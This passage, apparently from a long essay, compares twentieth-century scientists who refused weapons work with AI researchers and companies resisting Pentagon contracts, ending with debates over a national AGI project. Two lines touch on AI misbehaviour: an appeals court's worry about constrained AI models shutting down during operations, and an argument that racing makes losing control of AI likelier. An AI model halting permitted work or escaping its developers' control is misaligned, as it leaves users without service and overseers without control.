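Pyotr Kapitsa had a reputation in the West for refusing to build a bomb for Stalin. The story probably came from Lavrentiy Beria, who, according to the historian David Holloway in The New York Review of Books, spread a rumor that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and did not want to work on the bomb. Western readers later took the rumor as evidence of a moral stand, but Kapitsa's letters to Stalin, published in Moscow in 1989, do not support that reading.

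Kapitsa had spent thirteen years at Cambridge before the Soviet authorities stopped him from returning there in 1934. During the war he ran the country's oxygen industry, using a process he had invented. In August 1945 he joined the Special Committee, chaired by Beria, that was in charge of the bomb. Kurchatov was the only other scientist among its nine members.

On October 3 Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that it was time for men like Beria to learn respect for scientists. He said scientists would one day need the standing that church patriarchs had once had beside the emperor, and he asked to give up his posts. Stalin did not reply, and on November 25 Kapitsa wrote again. He complained that Beria had the conductor's baton, but a conductor ought to understand the score. Kapitsa wanted a single plan with one person in command, a cheaper and quicker route than copying the Americans, and a rule that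 a scientist must sign administrators' orders. He wrote that he felt responsible for the whole project but had "no power to do things my way".

Kapitsa suggested how to build the bomb faster, which someone who objected to it would hardly have done. In his study of the letters, *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, the historian Alexei Kozhevnikov (1991) thinks that the offers to resign may have been rhetoric, and that Kapitsa's main message was that he could do a better job with more authority. Kapitsa also wrote that leaders should be chosen for their accomplishments, not their promises, which was a common complaint about Kurchatov.

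Kapitsa may have had a private moral objection that he left out of his letters, because it would have been reckless to mention one to Stalin. But Pavel Rubinin, an admirer who was Kapitsa's assistant for almost thirty years, did not mention one either. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview with Pavel Rubinin, July 1992*, he attributed the conflict to Kapitsa's independence and his views on how the state should treat scientists. While in disgrace, Kapitsa worked on using beams of energy to shoot down aircraft and missiles, and tried to interest Soviet leaders in the military uses of his research. That is strong evidence that he had no general objection to weapons work.

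Stalin released Kapitsa from the committee in December 1945 but left him in charge of oxygen. The following April, Stalin wrote that he was thinking of meeting him. Beria then asked permission to arrest Kapitsa. "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him," Stalin replied, according to a general who told Kapitsa he had been in the room. A government commission packed with rival engineers condemned the oxygen process, and in August 1946 Kapitsa lost both the oxygen agency and his institute.

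The dispute over Kapitsa's oxygen work was more than a pretext for his dismissal. In August 1945, six weeks before Kapitsa first complained about Beria, a rival manager wrote to Stalin accusing Kapitsa of blocking other people's inventions. Kapitsa would have had enemies in industry even if he had never sat on the bomb committee.

Kapitsa's punishment was severe, though milder than some accounts suggest. Rubinin says that he lived under a constant threat of arrest or a staged accident, and the threat was real. Rubinin also says that Kapitsa never left his country house in those years, but he taught at Moscow University until January 1950, when he lost that job after missing the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. A year later, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who had carried out the order to dismiss him from the institute, quietly arranged a research position for him. Kapitsa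 got his institute back in January 1955, after Stalin's death and Beria's fall.

### Al-Shahristani's eleven years

Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear chemist who advised Iraq's atomic energy commission, suffered the most of anyone in this history who is known to have refused and survived. Security officers arrested him in December 1979 and tortured him. He remained in prison, much of the time in solitary confinement, until he escaped from Abu Ghraib during the Gulf War in early 1991.

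Al-Shahristani was a devout Shia who, by his own later accounts, was arrested for criticizing the government's persecution of religious opponents. The demand to work on a bomb came afterward, when he was already a prisoner and had been tortured. The short version of his story, in which Saddam Hussein jailed him for refusing to build a bomb, reverses this order. Saddam's half-brother Barzan al-Tikriti, the head of intelligence, visited him and offered him his freedom in return for the work. Al-Shahristani said that this would not be a service to his country.

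If his account is right, he was in prison for other reasons when he refused, and he could probably have gotten out by agreeing. That makes his refusal more impressive, because he already knew what his jailers could do to him. It also makes it harder to tell how much he suffered for refusing, since a Shia critic of Saddam might have spent years in prison anyway. Saddam's government detained Jafar Dhia Jafar for supporting him, but Jafar accepted the same kind of offer in 1981 and went on to lead the program.

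Al-Shahristani had some protection that an ordinary prisoner lacked, because he was well known to foreign scientists and more useful alive. He became Iraq's oil minister in 2006.

### Pasechnik and Mirzayanov

Vladimir Pasechnik and Vil Mirzayanov had worked in secret Soviet programs for years before they broke with them. Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He contacted the British embassy during a business trip to France in October 1989 and defected. He told the British that the program was far larger than Western governments had supposed and included work on altering disease agents to make them more dangerous.

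Pasechnik's information had effects that a resignation could not have had. The British and American governments used it to confront Soviet leaders in 1990, and in January 1991 their experts visited several Biopreparat sites. The Soviets asked to see American sites in return. After that tour, in December, Ken Alibek no longer believed that the United States had a program. Pasechnik's defection therefore contributed to that of Alibek, a more senior colleague, three years later.

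The program did not stop in 1989 or 1990. Its managers prepared for the visits by cleaning up and lying, and Alibek took part in this. Pasechnik could not go home and spent the rest of his life in Britain, where he worked on treatments for infectious disease and died in 2001.

Mirzayanov was a chemist at the main Soviet institute for chemical weapons, in Moscow. His job was to keep foreign spies from detecting its work, so he knew that the institute was developing a new class of nerve agents while Soviet diplomats were negotiating a ban. In October 1991 he published an article about the program. Few people noticed it, but he lost his job. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, published another in *Moscow News*. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov the next month and charged him with revealing state secrets.

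He spent less than two weeks in jail that time. When he refused to attend his closed trial in early 1994, the judge sent him back to jail for several more weeks. Scientists and human rights groups abroad campaigned for him, and prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994. He later moved to the United States. The state had undermined its own case, because charging him with betraying a secret program amounted to admitting that the program existed.

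Mirzayanov had warned the public about the new agents before governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the treaty's lists of chemicals for special controls left them out. The treaty still banned using them as weapons, because it covers any toxic chemical meant for that purpose, but its inspectors paid them less attention. Governments took 27 years from Mirzayanov's warning to add them to the lists. They did so in 2019, after attackers had used one on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury.

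### A pledge against missile-defense money

In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge neither to seek nor to accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a defense against nuclear missiles. Signers thought the defense would not work and would speed up the arms race. By the spring of 1986, about 6,500 scientists and graduate students had signed, including a majority of the faculty in the country's leading physics departments.

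Unlike the other refusals, the pledge was collective and open, so nobody had to go first alone. Signers also did not have to give up their jobs, since most could get funding elsewhere. A young researcher whose adviser depended on military grants had more to lose than a tenured professor, but far less than a scientist who refused in Moscow or Baghdad.

The program's managers had been claiming that universities were eager to take part, and the pledge made this claim hard to repeat. It also gave newspapers and members of Congress a simple measure of what physicists thought. But the government still found university researchers willing to take the money, and the program went on. Congress regularly gave Reagan less for it than he requested, but it would have done so anyway because of cost, arms-control treaties and doubts about the technology, and the pledge's effect on the budget is impossible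 to isolate.

### What each refusal cost

| Who and when | What they did | What it cost | Who knew at the time | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meitner, during the war | Declined to join the British team going to the Manhattan Project | A chance to leave a poor position in Sweden | Friends and colleagues | Nothing known |
| Volney Wilson, 1940 | Refused bomb work, then joined in January 1942 | Nothing known | Compton | Nothing known |
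| Rotblat, 1944 | Left Los Alamos | A spy dossier, enforced silence, no entry to the United States until 1964 | Chadwick and security officers | No known delay; long-term influence through Pugwash |
| Kapitsa, 1945 | Asked Stalin to release him from the bomb committee | His institute for more than eight years, and danger of arrest | Soviet leaders; rumors abroad | No known delay |
| Al-Shahristani, about 1980 | Refused to work on a bomb while in custody | Torture and about eleven years in prison, partly for other reasons | The regime, colleagues, some foreign scientists | Possibly a short delay |
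| Pasechnik, 1989 | Defected and described the Soviet program | Permanent exile | British and American governments | Exposed the program and led to foreign visits |
| Mirzayanov, 1991–92 | Published what he knew | His job, two spells in jail, a trial | Newspaper readers worldwide | Warned the public years before governments listed the agents |
| Signers of the missile-defense pledge, 1985–86 | Refused research money | Grants, for those who would otherwise have applied | The public and Congress | Weakened the claim of scientific support |

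The consequences of refusing or leaving depended much more on the government than on the act. Rotblat left a weapons laboratory in the middle of a war and went home to a good university post, while Kapitsa, who wanted the bomb built faster, came close to arrest. The date also mattered a great deal within a single country. What Mirzayanov did in 1992 would very probably have gotten him shot forty years earlier.

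### "Someone else will do it"

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) invented an example that strongly favors the replaceability argument. George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such work. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will pursue the research more zealously.

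If only results count, George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will come more slowly. Williams thought many people would wonder whether this could be the right answer. In his view, each of us is especially responsible for what we do ourselves, more than for what we fail to stop others from doing. He argued that it attacks George's integrity to require him, for the sake of results, to set aside the convictions he has built his life on just because of what another chemist would do.

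A defender of the older chemist can reply that the people those weapons might kill would care much more about the results than about George's integrity. That reply is fair only if George really would slow the work down, which is a demanding condition because he would have to do the job worse than his rival for as long as he held it. Lev Landau did try to do as little as he could. Hans Bethe, who gave replaceability as one of his reasons for helping with the hydrogen bomb, did not work on it half-heartedly. A scientist who takes the job to keep out someone more zealous, and then works with zeal himself, can no longer use that argument to justify taking it.

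George also knows that the post will be filled, and by whom, which a real scientist almost never knows. In practice, the post may stay empty for a while or go to someone less able. If a program takes six months to replace a specialist and the replacement is four-fifths as good, the program loses half a year of the specialist's work and a fifth of what the specialist would have done after that. This loss is tiny in a project with thousands of scientists, but it could matter in a program like Iraq's, which had few people with the right training.

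Jonathan Glover's essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) addresses the related excuse that one person's share is too small to count. Glover imagined a hundred hungry bandits who raid a village of a hundred people and each eat one villager's lunch. The bandits begin to have doubts, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every one of the hundred bowls, and no villager can notice what any one bandit took. The villagers end up as hungry as they were after the first raid. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole.

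In Jonathan Glover's example, 100 bandits each steal one bean from each of 100 villagers' bowls, so no single bandit does noticeable harm, but the villagers lose their lunch. Compartmentalized work fits this example very well. Leslie Groves divided the Manhattan Project into small tasks, none of which looked like killing anyone, but together they destroyed two cities. A different excuse is that someone else would do the work if you refused. Glover accepted that this is sometimes sound as far as the direct results go, but he thought that people who use it tend to forget the indirect ones, such as the example they set for others. He also had little sympathy for refusing only to keep one's own hands clean.

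Joseph Rotblat's experience supports both philosophers. He told Sherwin that he felt an extra responsibility because he had started work on the bomb in Britain, after proposing it himself to Chadwick in 1939. His teacher in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, had checked his rough calculations and told him to follow his own conscience, but said he would not work on such a thing himself. Rotblat did not know that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls would soon reach the same idea independently in Birmingham. Britain would therefore have had a bomb project even if he had followed Wertenstein's example. His early work, at least, was replaceable, yet he still felt responsible for it, as Williams would have expected.

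Watkins makes the opposite argument, that nobody could have built the bomb if every scientist had refused to work on it. This is true, but it gives an individual scientist a reason to refuse only if others are likely to refuse too, and secrecy makes that hard to find out. Physicists at Los Alamos could not count the colleagues who agreed with them, but in 1986 a physicist at Cornell could read the names of thousands who had signed a public pledge. If many people keep working only because they expect everyone else to, such a pledge can change the facts that the replaceability argument relies on.

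The argument that someone else would do the work is weakest for people who start programs, as Nassir al-Hindawi and Yuri Ovchinnikov did. It is also weak for anyone who knows enough to expose a program, because it ignores what a scientist can tell people after leaving. Biopreparat could not undo what Pasechnik had told the British by appointing another director in Leningrad.

### When a refusal made a difference

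Al-Shahristani's case is the best evidence that a refusal delayed a weapon, but it is weak. Iraq had no organized program between Saddam's order for a bomb in December 1979 and the Israeli raid of June 1981, and for most of that time two of the scientists best qualified to lead one were in custody. But Saddam had detained them himself, so he was partly responsible for the loss, and the raid gave him a new reason to press ahead. Serious work began once he released Jafar.

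None of the other refusals seems to have held up a program. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb less than four years after Kapitsa left the committee, using the American design he had not wanted to copy. Los Alamos tested its bomb seven months after Rotblat left. Large, well-funded programs could absorb the loss of almost anyone. A refusal by several senior people at once might have had more effect. In 1952, scientists at Camp Detrick won concessions from the Army by threatening to resign, though they were not asking it to stop making weapons.

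Informing outsiders did more than refusing early. Pasechnik and Mirzayanov could give governments information to act on because they had stayed long enough to know a great deal, whereas Meitner, who took no part, had nothing to disclose. Pasechnik ran an institute that served an illegal weapons program for years, then did more than anyone else to expose it. His usefulness as a witness does not excuse the earlier work, and scientists who tell themselves they are staying in order to speak out later usually do not speak out.

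Refusers persuaded few of their colleagues at the time. Born advised his assistant Klaus Fuchs not to join the British project, but Fuchs joined anyway and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Rotblat thought he had perhaps mentioned Groves's remark about the Russians to one colleague at Los Alamos, and otherwise kept quiet until he was back in Britain. After Hiroshima, he proposed a moratorium on nuclear weapons research. According to Underwood, Rotblat's colleagues in Liverpool seem to have welcomed the idea, but left-wing physicists such as Patrick Blackett opposed it most harshly because they thought it would leave the United States with a monopoly until the Soviets had a bomb.

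Rotblat had much more influence later, through the Pugwash conferences. Having left Los Alamos gave him an authority in disarmament work that few others had. But he published his full account only in 1985, after forty years of campaigning, so the campaigning probably did more to make his departure famous than the departure did to help the campaigning.

### The refusals nobody recorded

The people in the table are there because they were famous for something else, had secrets to sell or publish, or had a friend who wrote about them. Most people who refused weapons work probably did so by not answering a letter, or by taking another job and telling the employer that it paid better, so their names do not appear in any archive of dissent. Workers who quit Hanford gave reasons such as illness and bad conditions. If any of them left because they had guessed what the site was for, the payroll office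 had no reason to record it.

The famous cases distort the picture of what happened to people who refused, in opposite directions in different countries. In the United States and Britain, they probably make refusing look more damaging than it was, because people who quietly went back to teaching suffered nothing that journalists would report. In Stalin's Soviet Union and Saddam's Iraq, they probably make it look less dangerous. Kapitsa and al-Shahristani lived to be interviewed and published, but a junior engineer who refused and disappeared into a camp could not tell anyone why, and any surviving police file may give a different charge. Van Rensburg, who said he was afraid to leave Roodeplaat, was judging the risk from cases like these, which he had heard about but which are mostly unknown to historians.

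People whose reasons sound noble are also more likely to be recorded. Rotblat's reason was easier to tell than that of a man who left because he disliked his boss and also felt uneasy about the bomb, and a historian looking for moral refusals would probably overlook such a man. Kapitsa's quarrel, by contrast, was over authority, but other people turned it into a moral stand.

Watkins ended his article by asking readers for the names of other people who had refused to build the bomb. One person he was looking for was a student of Born's. Born had written that both of the Scottish students who worked with him at Edinburgh "deserted" physics. One, Helen Smith, gave it up after Hiroshima and became a lawyer in Aberdeen. Born did not name the other or say why that student left.

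## What AI researchers say and do about military work

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have left much more evidence of their views on weapons work than the twentieth-century scientists who quietly turned it down. Survey teams have asked them directly about military work, and some who quit over it have published their reasons.

### Three surveys

In 2018 a protest at Google against a Pentagon contract led newspapers to describe a rift between the technology industry and the military. To find out whether the protesters were typical, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed people with AI skills at American companies for *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They emailed about 4,000 people in the spring of 2020, and 160 replied. Asked how they felt about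 working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent neutral and less than a quarter negative.

Willingness depended heavily on the project. The researchers described one of five hypothetical contracts to each respondent. Of those asked about using AI to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86 percent were willing to work on it. Of those asked about giving American soldiers augmented-reality headsets for battle, 42 percent were. Each group had only 19 to 27 people, so 42 percent was about eight people, but the gap is large. Even the battlefield contract was fairly mild, since a headset does not select targets.

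The survey had a response rate of 4 percent, so the people who answered may have differed from those who didn't. Respondents who had already worked on Pentagon projects were more positive than other respondents. The survey cannot show whether the work had changed their minds or people who liked the military were more willing to do it.

Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked machine learning researchers about weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. They contacted 3,030 researchers in the fall of 2019, and 524 replied. Of those who rated such weapons, 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on them, but only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Views on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies fell in between. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their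 organization decided to work on such weapons.

Researchers can tell a survey team that they would resign without having to do it. In April 2026 Google signed a Pentagon contract that did not rule out the weapons covered by the survey, and the press has reported only a few resignations over it. The comparison is not exact, because respondents were asked about an employer that had decided to work on these weapons, while the contract left the question open. But a real employer will seldom announce such a decision as plainly as it was described in the survey.

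*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, which had 4,260 usable responses from the summer of 2024 but did not focus on the military. Respondents were asked what one thing about AI worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11 percent. One answer in that category named "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations", but none of the fifteen most common topics was specifically about war. The figures on willingness to do military work therefore date from 2019 and 2020, before the Pentagon began pressuring chatbot makers.

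### Google's pledge and its removal

The 2018 protest began over a Google contract for Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started in 2017 to detect and classify objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter saying that the company "should not be in the business of war", according to Aiken and colleagues. Some walked out, several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse.

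Google also published principles that ruled out weapons meant mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the company dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract that year because of these principles.

The protesters changed Google's policy for almost seven years, and only a few left their jobs. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with Palantir and other companies, so the replaceability argument held for the project but not for Google, which became wary of defense work in general, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. In March 2026, The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials still hesitated to rely on Google because it had backed out once before.

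But the protesters had won only a company policy, which the company's leaders could change on their own. On February 4, 2025, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote a post announcing new principles that left out both prohibitions. In 2018 he had pledged never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis told staff that nothing had changed about the principles, a claim Turner calls impossible to reconcile with the removal. Turner says Google now judges projects by whether their benefits substantially outweigh their harms. He objects that people commit to principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them later.

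### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had no general objection to military work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on records The Intercept sued to obtain, includes Anthropic among the companies with close ties to the military. But Anthropic's contract forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their products, and in late February it gave Anthropic two days to drop its limits. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI announced its own deal the next day.

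In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. President Trump banned its products across the government. The company lost a $200 million contract, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, and says the designation has cost it billions in other business. By September the Pentagon's technology chief was saying that 90 percent of the department's classified AI work had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The Pentagon expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

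Two courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could legally designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

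Anthropic kept its limits, but OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to give the Pentagon terms like those Anthropic had refused, according to Fortune (2026). The refusal may still have improved one of those deals. Futurism's *Open Season* reports that OpenAI originally accepted "all lawful purposes", but after a public backlash its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to add protections on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The backlash also sent so many ChatGPT users to Claude that Claude's app topped the App Store. However, Turner writes that some analysts found wide loopholes in OpenAI's contract.

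In this case a company rather than an individual scientist refused, and the government punished the company. Its researchers kept their jobs and salaries, though the company's losses may eventually reduce the value of their shares. The punishment was also a warning to every other AI company with government customers.

### Letters and resignations at Google

More than 1,000 current and former workers at OpenAI and Google signed a letter urging their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands. Turner thought that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but that it could not easily replace a few stars. He concentrated instead on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the same 2018 pledge as Hassabis. Turner was using the replaceability argument as a tactic, and the threatened resignations at Camp Detrick in 1952 gave some reason to think it could work.

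About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean. On March 9 Dean joined other AI professionals in a court brief supporting Anthropic. His involvement added to the Pentagon's doubts about Google. Turner also spent vacation days drafting 25 pages of contract terms, including a review body with seats for Google's cloud sales division. Hassabis passed the draft to senior policy staff, who, by Turner's account, never evaluated it.

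In late April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported the letter on April 27, and news that Google had signed a contract for such work came the same day. In a post that Fortune quotes, Turner wrote that Google "affirms it can't veto usage". He adds in his essay that the contract's wording on how the military "should not" use the AI is not binding.

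The same tactics had worked in 2018, when Pichai risked losing one contract. In 2026, he had just watched the government try to cut a competitor off from its customers. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration partly explains the silence of prominent people in the field. He had urged Google's lawyers to support Anthropic in court because the government could later use the same threat against Google. Microsoft supported Anthropic, but Google did not.

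Turner resigned. A Google director followed in June, saying management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Dean had left by early August but has not publicly connected his departure with the deal. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, left in October. She had stopped working the day after the April announcement, using sick leave and vacation time (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

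All of them gave up well-paid jobs, but unlike Rotblat they could tell their colleagues why. Liguori sent her colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human". None of this led to a binding change to the contract. Turner thinks he may have made the Pentagon hesitate for a while. He also reports that Google withdrew from bidding on a drone contract after an ethics review.

On May 5, DeepMind staff in Britain asked management to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, in an effort to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Nolan (2026) writes in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that theirs would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory. A union could give objectors a way to refuse together, as the missile-defense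 pledge did for physicists in the 1980s. It could also bargain over military contracts, which individual employees can only protest.

### Why some take the work

Aiken and colleagues asked an open question about the best reason to work on a Pentagon project. About 65 percent of respondents mentioned doing good, most often for their country. A typical answer was "Helping protect my country and its citizens". About 40 percent mentioned research and funding, and one person wrote only "cool projects". When respondents chose from a list instead, interesting problems came first. Edward Teller and Robert Oppenheimer admitted to the same curiosity. Company leaders give other reasons in public.

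Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, wrote in 2020 that if the country asks soldiers to risk their lives, "we have a duty to give them what they need to do their job." Trump and Hegseth made a harsher version of this argument when they accused Anthropic of endangering American lives. The argument is strong for equipment that protects soldiers or helps them avoid hitting the wrong target. But it leaves out the people on the other side, and a weapon can save soldiers' lives while making it easier to start a war.

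Jeff Bezos of Amazon appealed to patriotic duty, saying the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. A related argument, close to the one Teller made to Szilard in 1945, is that voters elected the government, not the engineers. But an engineer who declines a contract does not overrule the voters, since the government can hire someone else, as it did when Anthropic refused.

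Competition with China is the current version of the race argument. According to Turner, who is hostile to the deal, Hassabis justified the policy change by saying that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would win out. Turner replies that someone who accepts all of this could still supply missile defense and refuse autonomous targeting. In the 2020 survey, 40 percent of respondents who already felt positive about Pentagon work said that a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9 percent of those who felt negative. The argument seems to strengthen existing willingness more than it changes minds.

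The last common reason is that people who stay involved can set limits. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in 2018 that working with the military would let the company take part in the debate about using new technology responsibly. Hassabis prefers a seat at the table to a formal oversight board, which he thinks "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch." Andrei Sakharov and Hans Bethe also stayed partly to have influence, and both could later point to examples of it. By Turner's account, Hassabis was at the table for the Pentagon contract, and it contains no binding limits. Google's decision to give up the drone contract counts in favor of Hassabis's view, as do the changes that Altman promised, though public anger prompted those changes.

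### Why others refuse

Some objectors oppose the killing itself. In the 2020 survey, 59 percent of respondents said the best reason to avoid military work was the risk of doing harm. One wrote that much of the Pentagon's work was "basically pointless murder" and that they would never take part. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, has said he is "very firmly against" military uses of AI because military organizations "put duty before morality".

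Liguori's objection is partly about general-purpose AI. She joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, but came to think that her employer was building technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". A researcher who improves a general model improves it for every customer, including the army. This makes it much harder to keep to peaceful work than it was for a physicist in 1943, who could work on radar instead of the bomb, as Volney Wilson did at first.

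Anthropic's objection was narrower. It argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of Americans violates their rights. Better models could remove the first objection but not the second. The employees who wrote to Pichai also raised reliability, saying that AI systems "do make mistakes," and added that the systems can centralize power. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes their conclusion that rejecting "any classified workloads" was the only way to be sure of avoiding harm. Their argument depends on their being unable to tell which classified uses were wrong, so it does not require that all of them were.

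Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), two researchers in Montreal, make the broadest case against military work in *The implicated scientist*. They call AI researchers "implicated subjects", the scholar Michael Rothberg's term for people who do no direct harm but contribute to a harmful system and benefit from it, in this case through grants, salaries and status. They recommend refusing military money where possible, even for basic research, which they think gives scientists a moral shelter while tying them to the military's aims. A majority of respondents in the 2020 survey said that a contract for basic research alone would make them more willing to do military-funded work, which suggests that many find that shelter attractive.

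The idea of implication is a poor guide to who ought to quit because it covers so many people, from the author of a published theorem to an engineer tuning a model for the army. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia partly answer this by saying that the term is not meant to assign guilt, and that more should be expected of tenured professors than of students, especially foreign students, who risk more by protesting.

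### What developers could know about Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Anthropic's deadline expired. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of the project Google had dropped, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

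Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. In June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Because the military keeps the evidence, Palantir's statement is weaker than it sounds.

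Amodei's ignorance is plausible. Before a war, a developer can measure how often a model misreads an image or repeats old information as if it were current. Afterward, the developer would need to know what officers asked the model, what it answered and whether anyone relied on the answer, and all of that is on classified networks. Officers had to decide on a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds. Many officers can check targets at once, but some may simply have approved what the software gave them. If so, a person made the decision and Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons was not broken, but the model could still have helped to kill the children.

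Anthropic's leaders may have had no way to find out what their model had done, whereas Daan Goosen and his colleagues in South Africa had agreed not to ask about their work. Still, a company can decide before signing a contract whether to insist on records that cleared auditors may inspect after a strike, roughly as Turner's 25-page proposal suggests. "A blindfold does not absolve responsibility," he writes of Google's contract. By his account, Google cannot forbid a use under that contract and gets no warning before one, so its engineers could be even less able than Amodei to say what their model had done.

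## How a secret or nationalized AI project would compare

The Google employees who objected to the Pentagon contract could argue with their managers, resign, tell reporters why and look for work at another AI company. Much of that would be difficult or illegal in a nationalized AI project, where a government owns, directs or closely controls advanced AI development. No country has announced such a project for the most capable models, but people with influence in Washington have asked for one, and in 2026 the federal government took much more control over American AI companies.

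### Proposals for a state project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The top one, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. Critics complained that the commission gave little evidence of a Chinese program to race against. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the "first mover" and that the government would need to work through contracts with AI companies. The University of California ran Los Alamos under a contract, so this arrangement would not necessarily be looser than a government laboratory.

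Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar forecast that June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could handle such a powerful technology or protect it from Chinese spies. In his account, the companies join more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred leading researchers move to a secure site, much as physicists moved to Los Alamos.

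In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) also want a large national effort, but they think the Apollo program is a better model than the Manhattan Project because it involved the whole of society. The choice would matter a lot to the people doing the work, because Apollo's engineers knew what they were building and could tell their families.

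In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue against the case for racing to build artificial superintelligence. Supporters of the race assume that the technology would give a country a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. On those assumptions, they argue, a state that expects to lose everything when its rival finishes has a strong reason to attack before then. They add that racing makes developers more likely to lose control of the system and endangers liberal democracy.

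They conclude that the competing countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, using invented scores, that a country gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if it holds back while the other races. Holding back is then the better choice if it thinks the other country is more likely than not to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would score 4 and both holding back would score 3, so racing would be the better choice whatever the other country did.

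The argument depends on leaders believing that winning the race is worse than having no race, and a president whose advisers promise him a controllable system may not believe it. Each side also needs a way to check on the other. Andrei Sakharov thought Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick, and in a trust dilemma that suspicion is enough to start the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

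In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought finds it very unclear whether one project would be better than several, but tentatively guesses that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power. Others reply that every additional project is another chance for somebody to build a dangerous system, and that centralizing might slow everyone down. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) studies a project that several governments would run together, an arrangement in which the partners would at least have a reason to watch each other.

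### Where American policy stands

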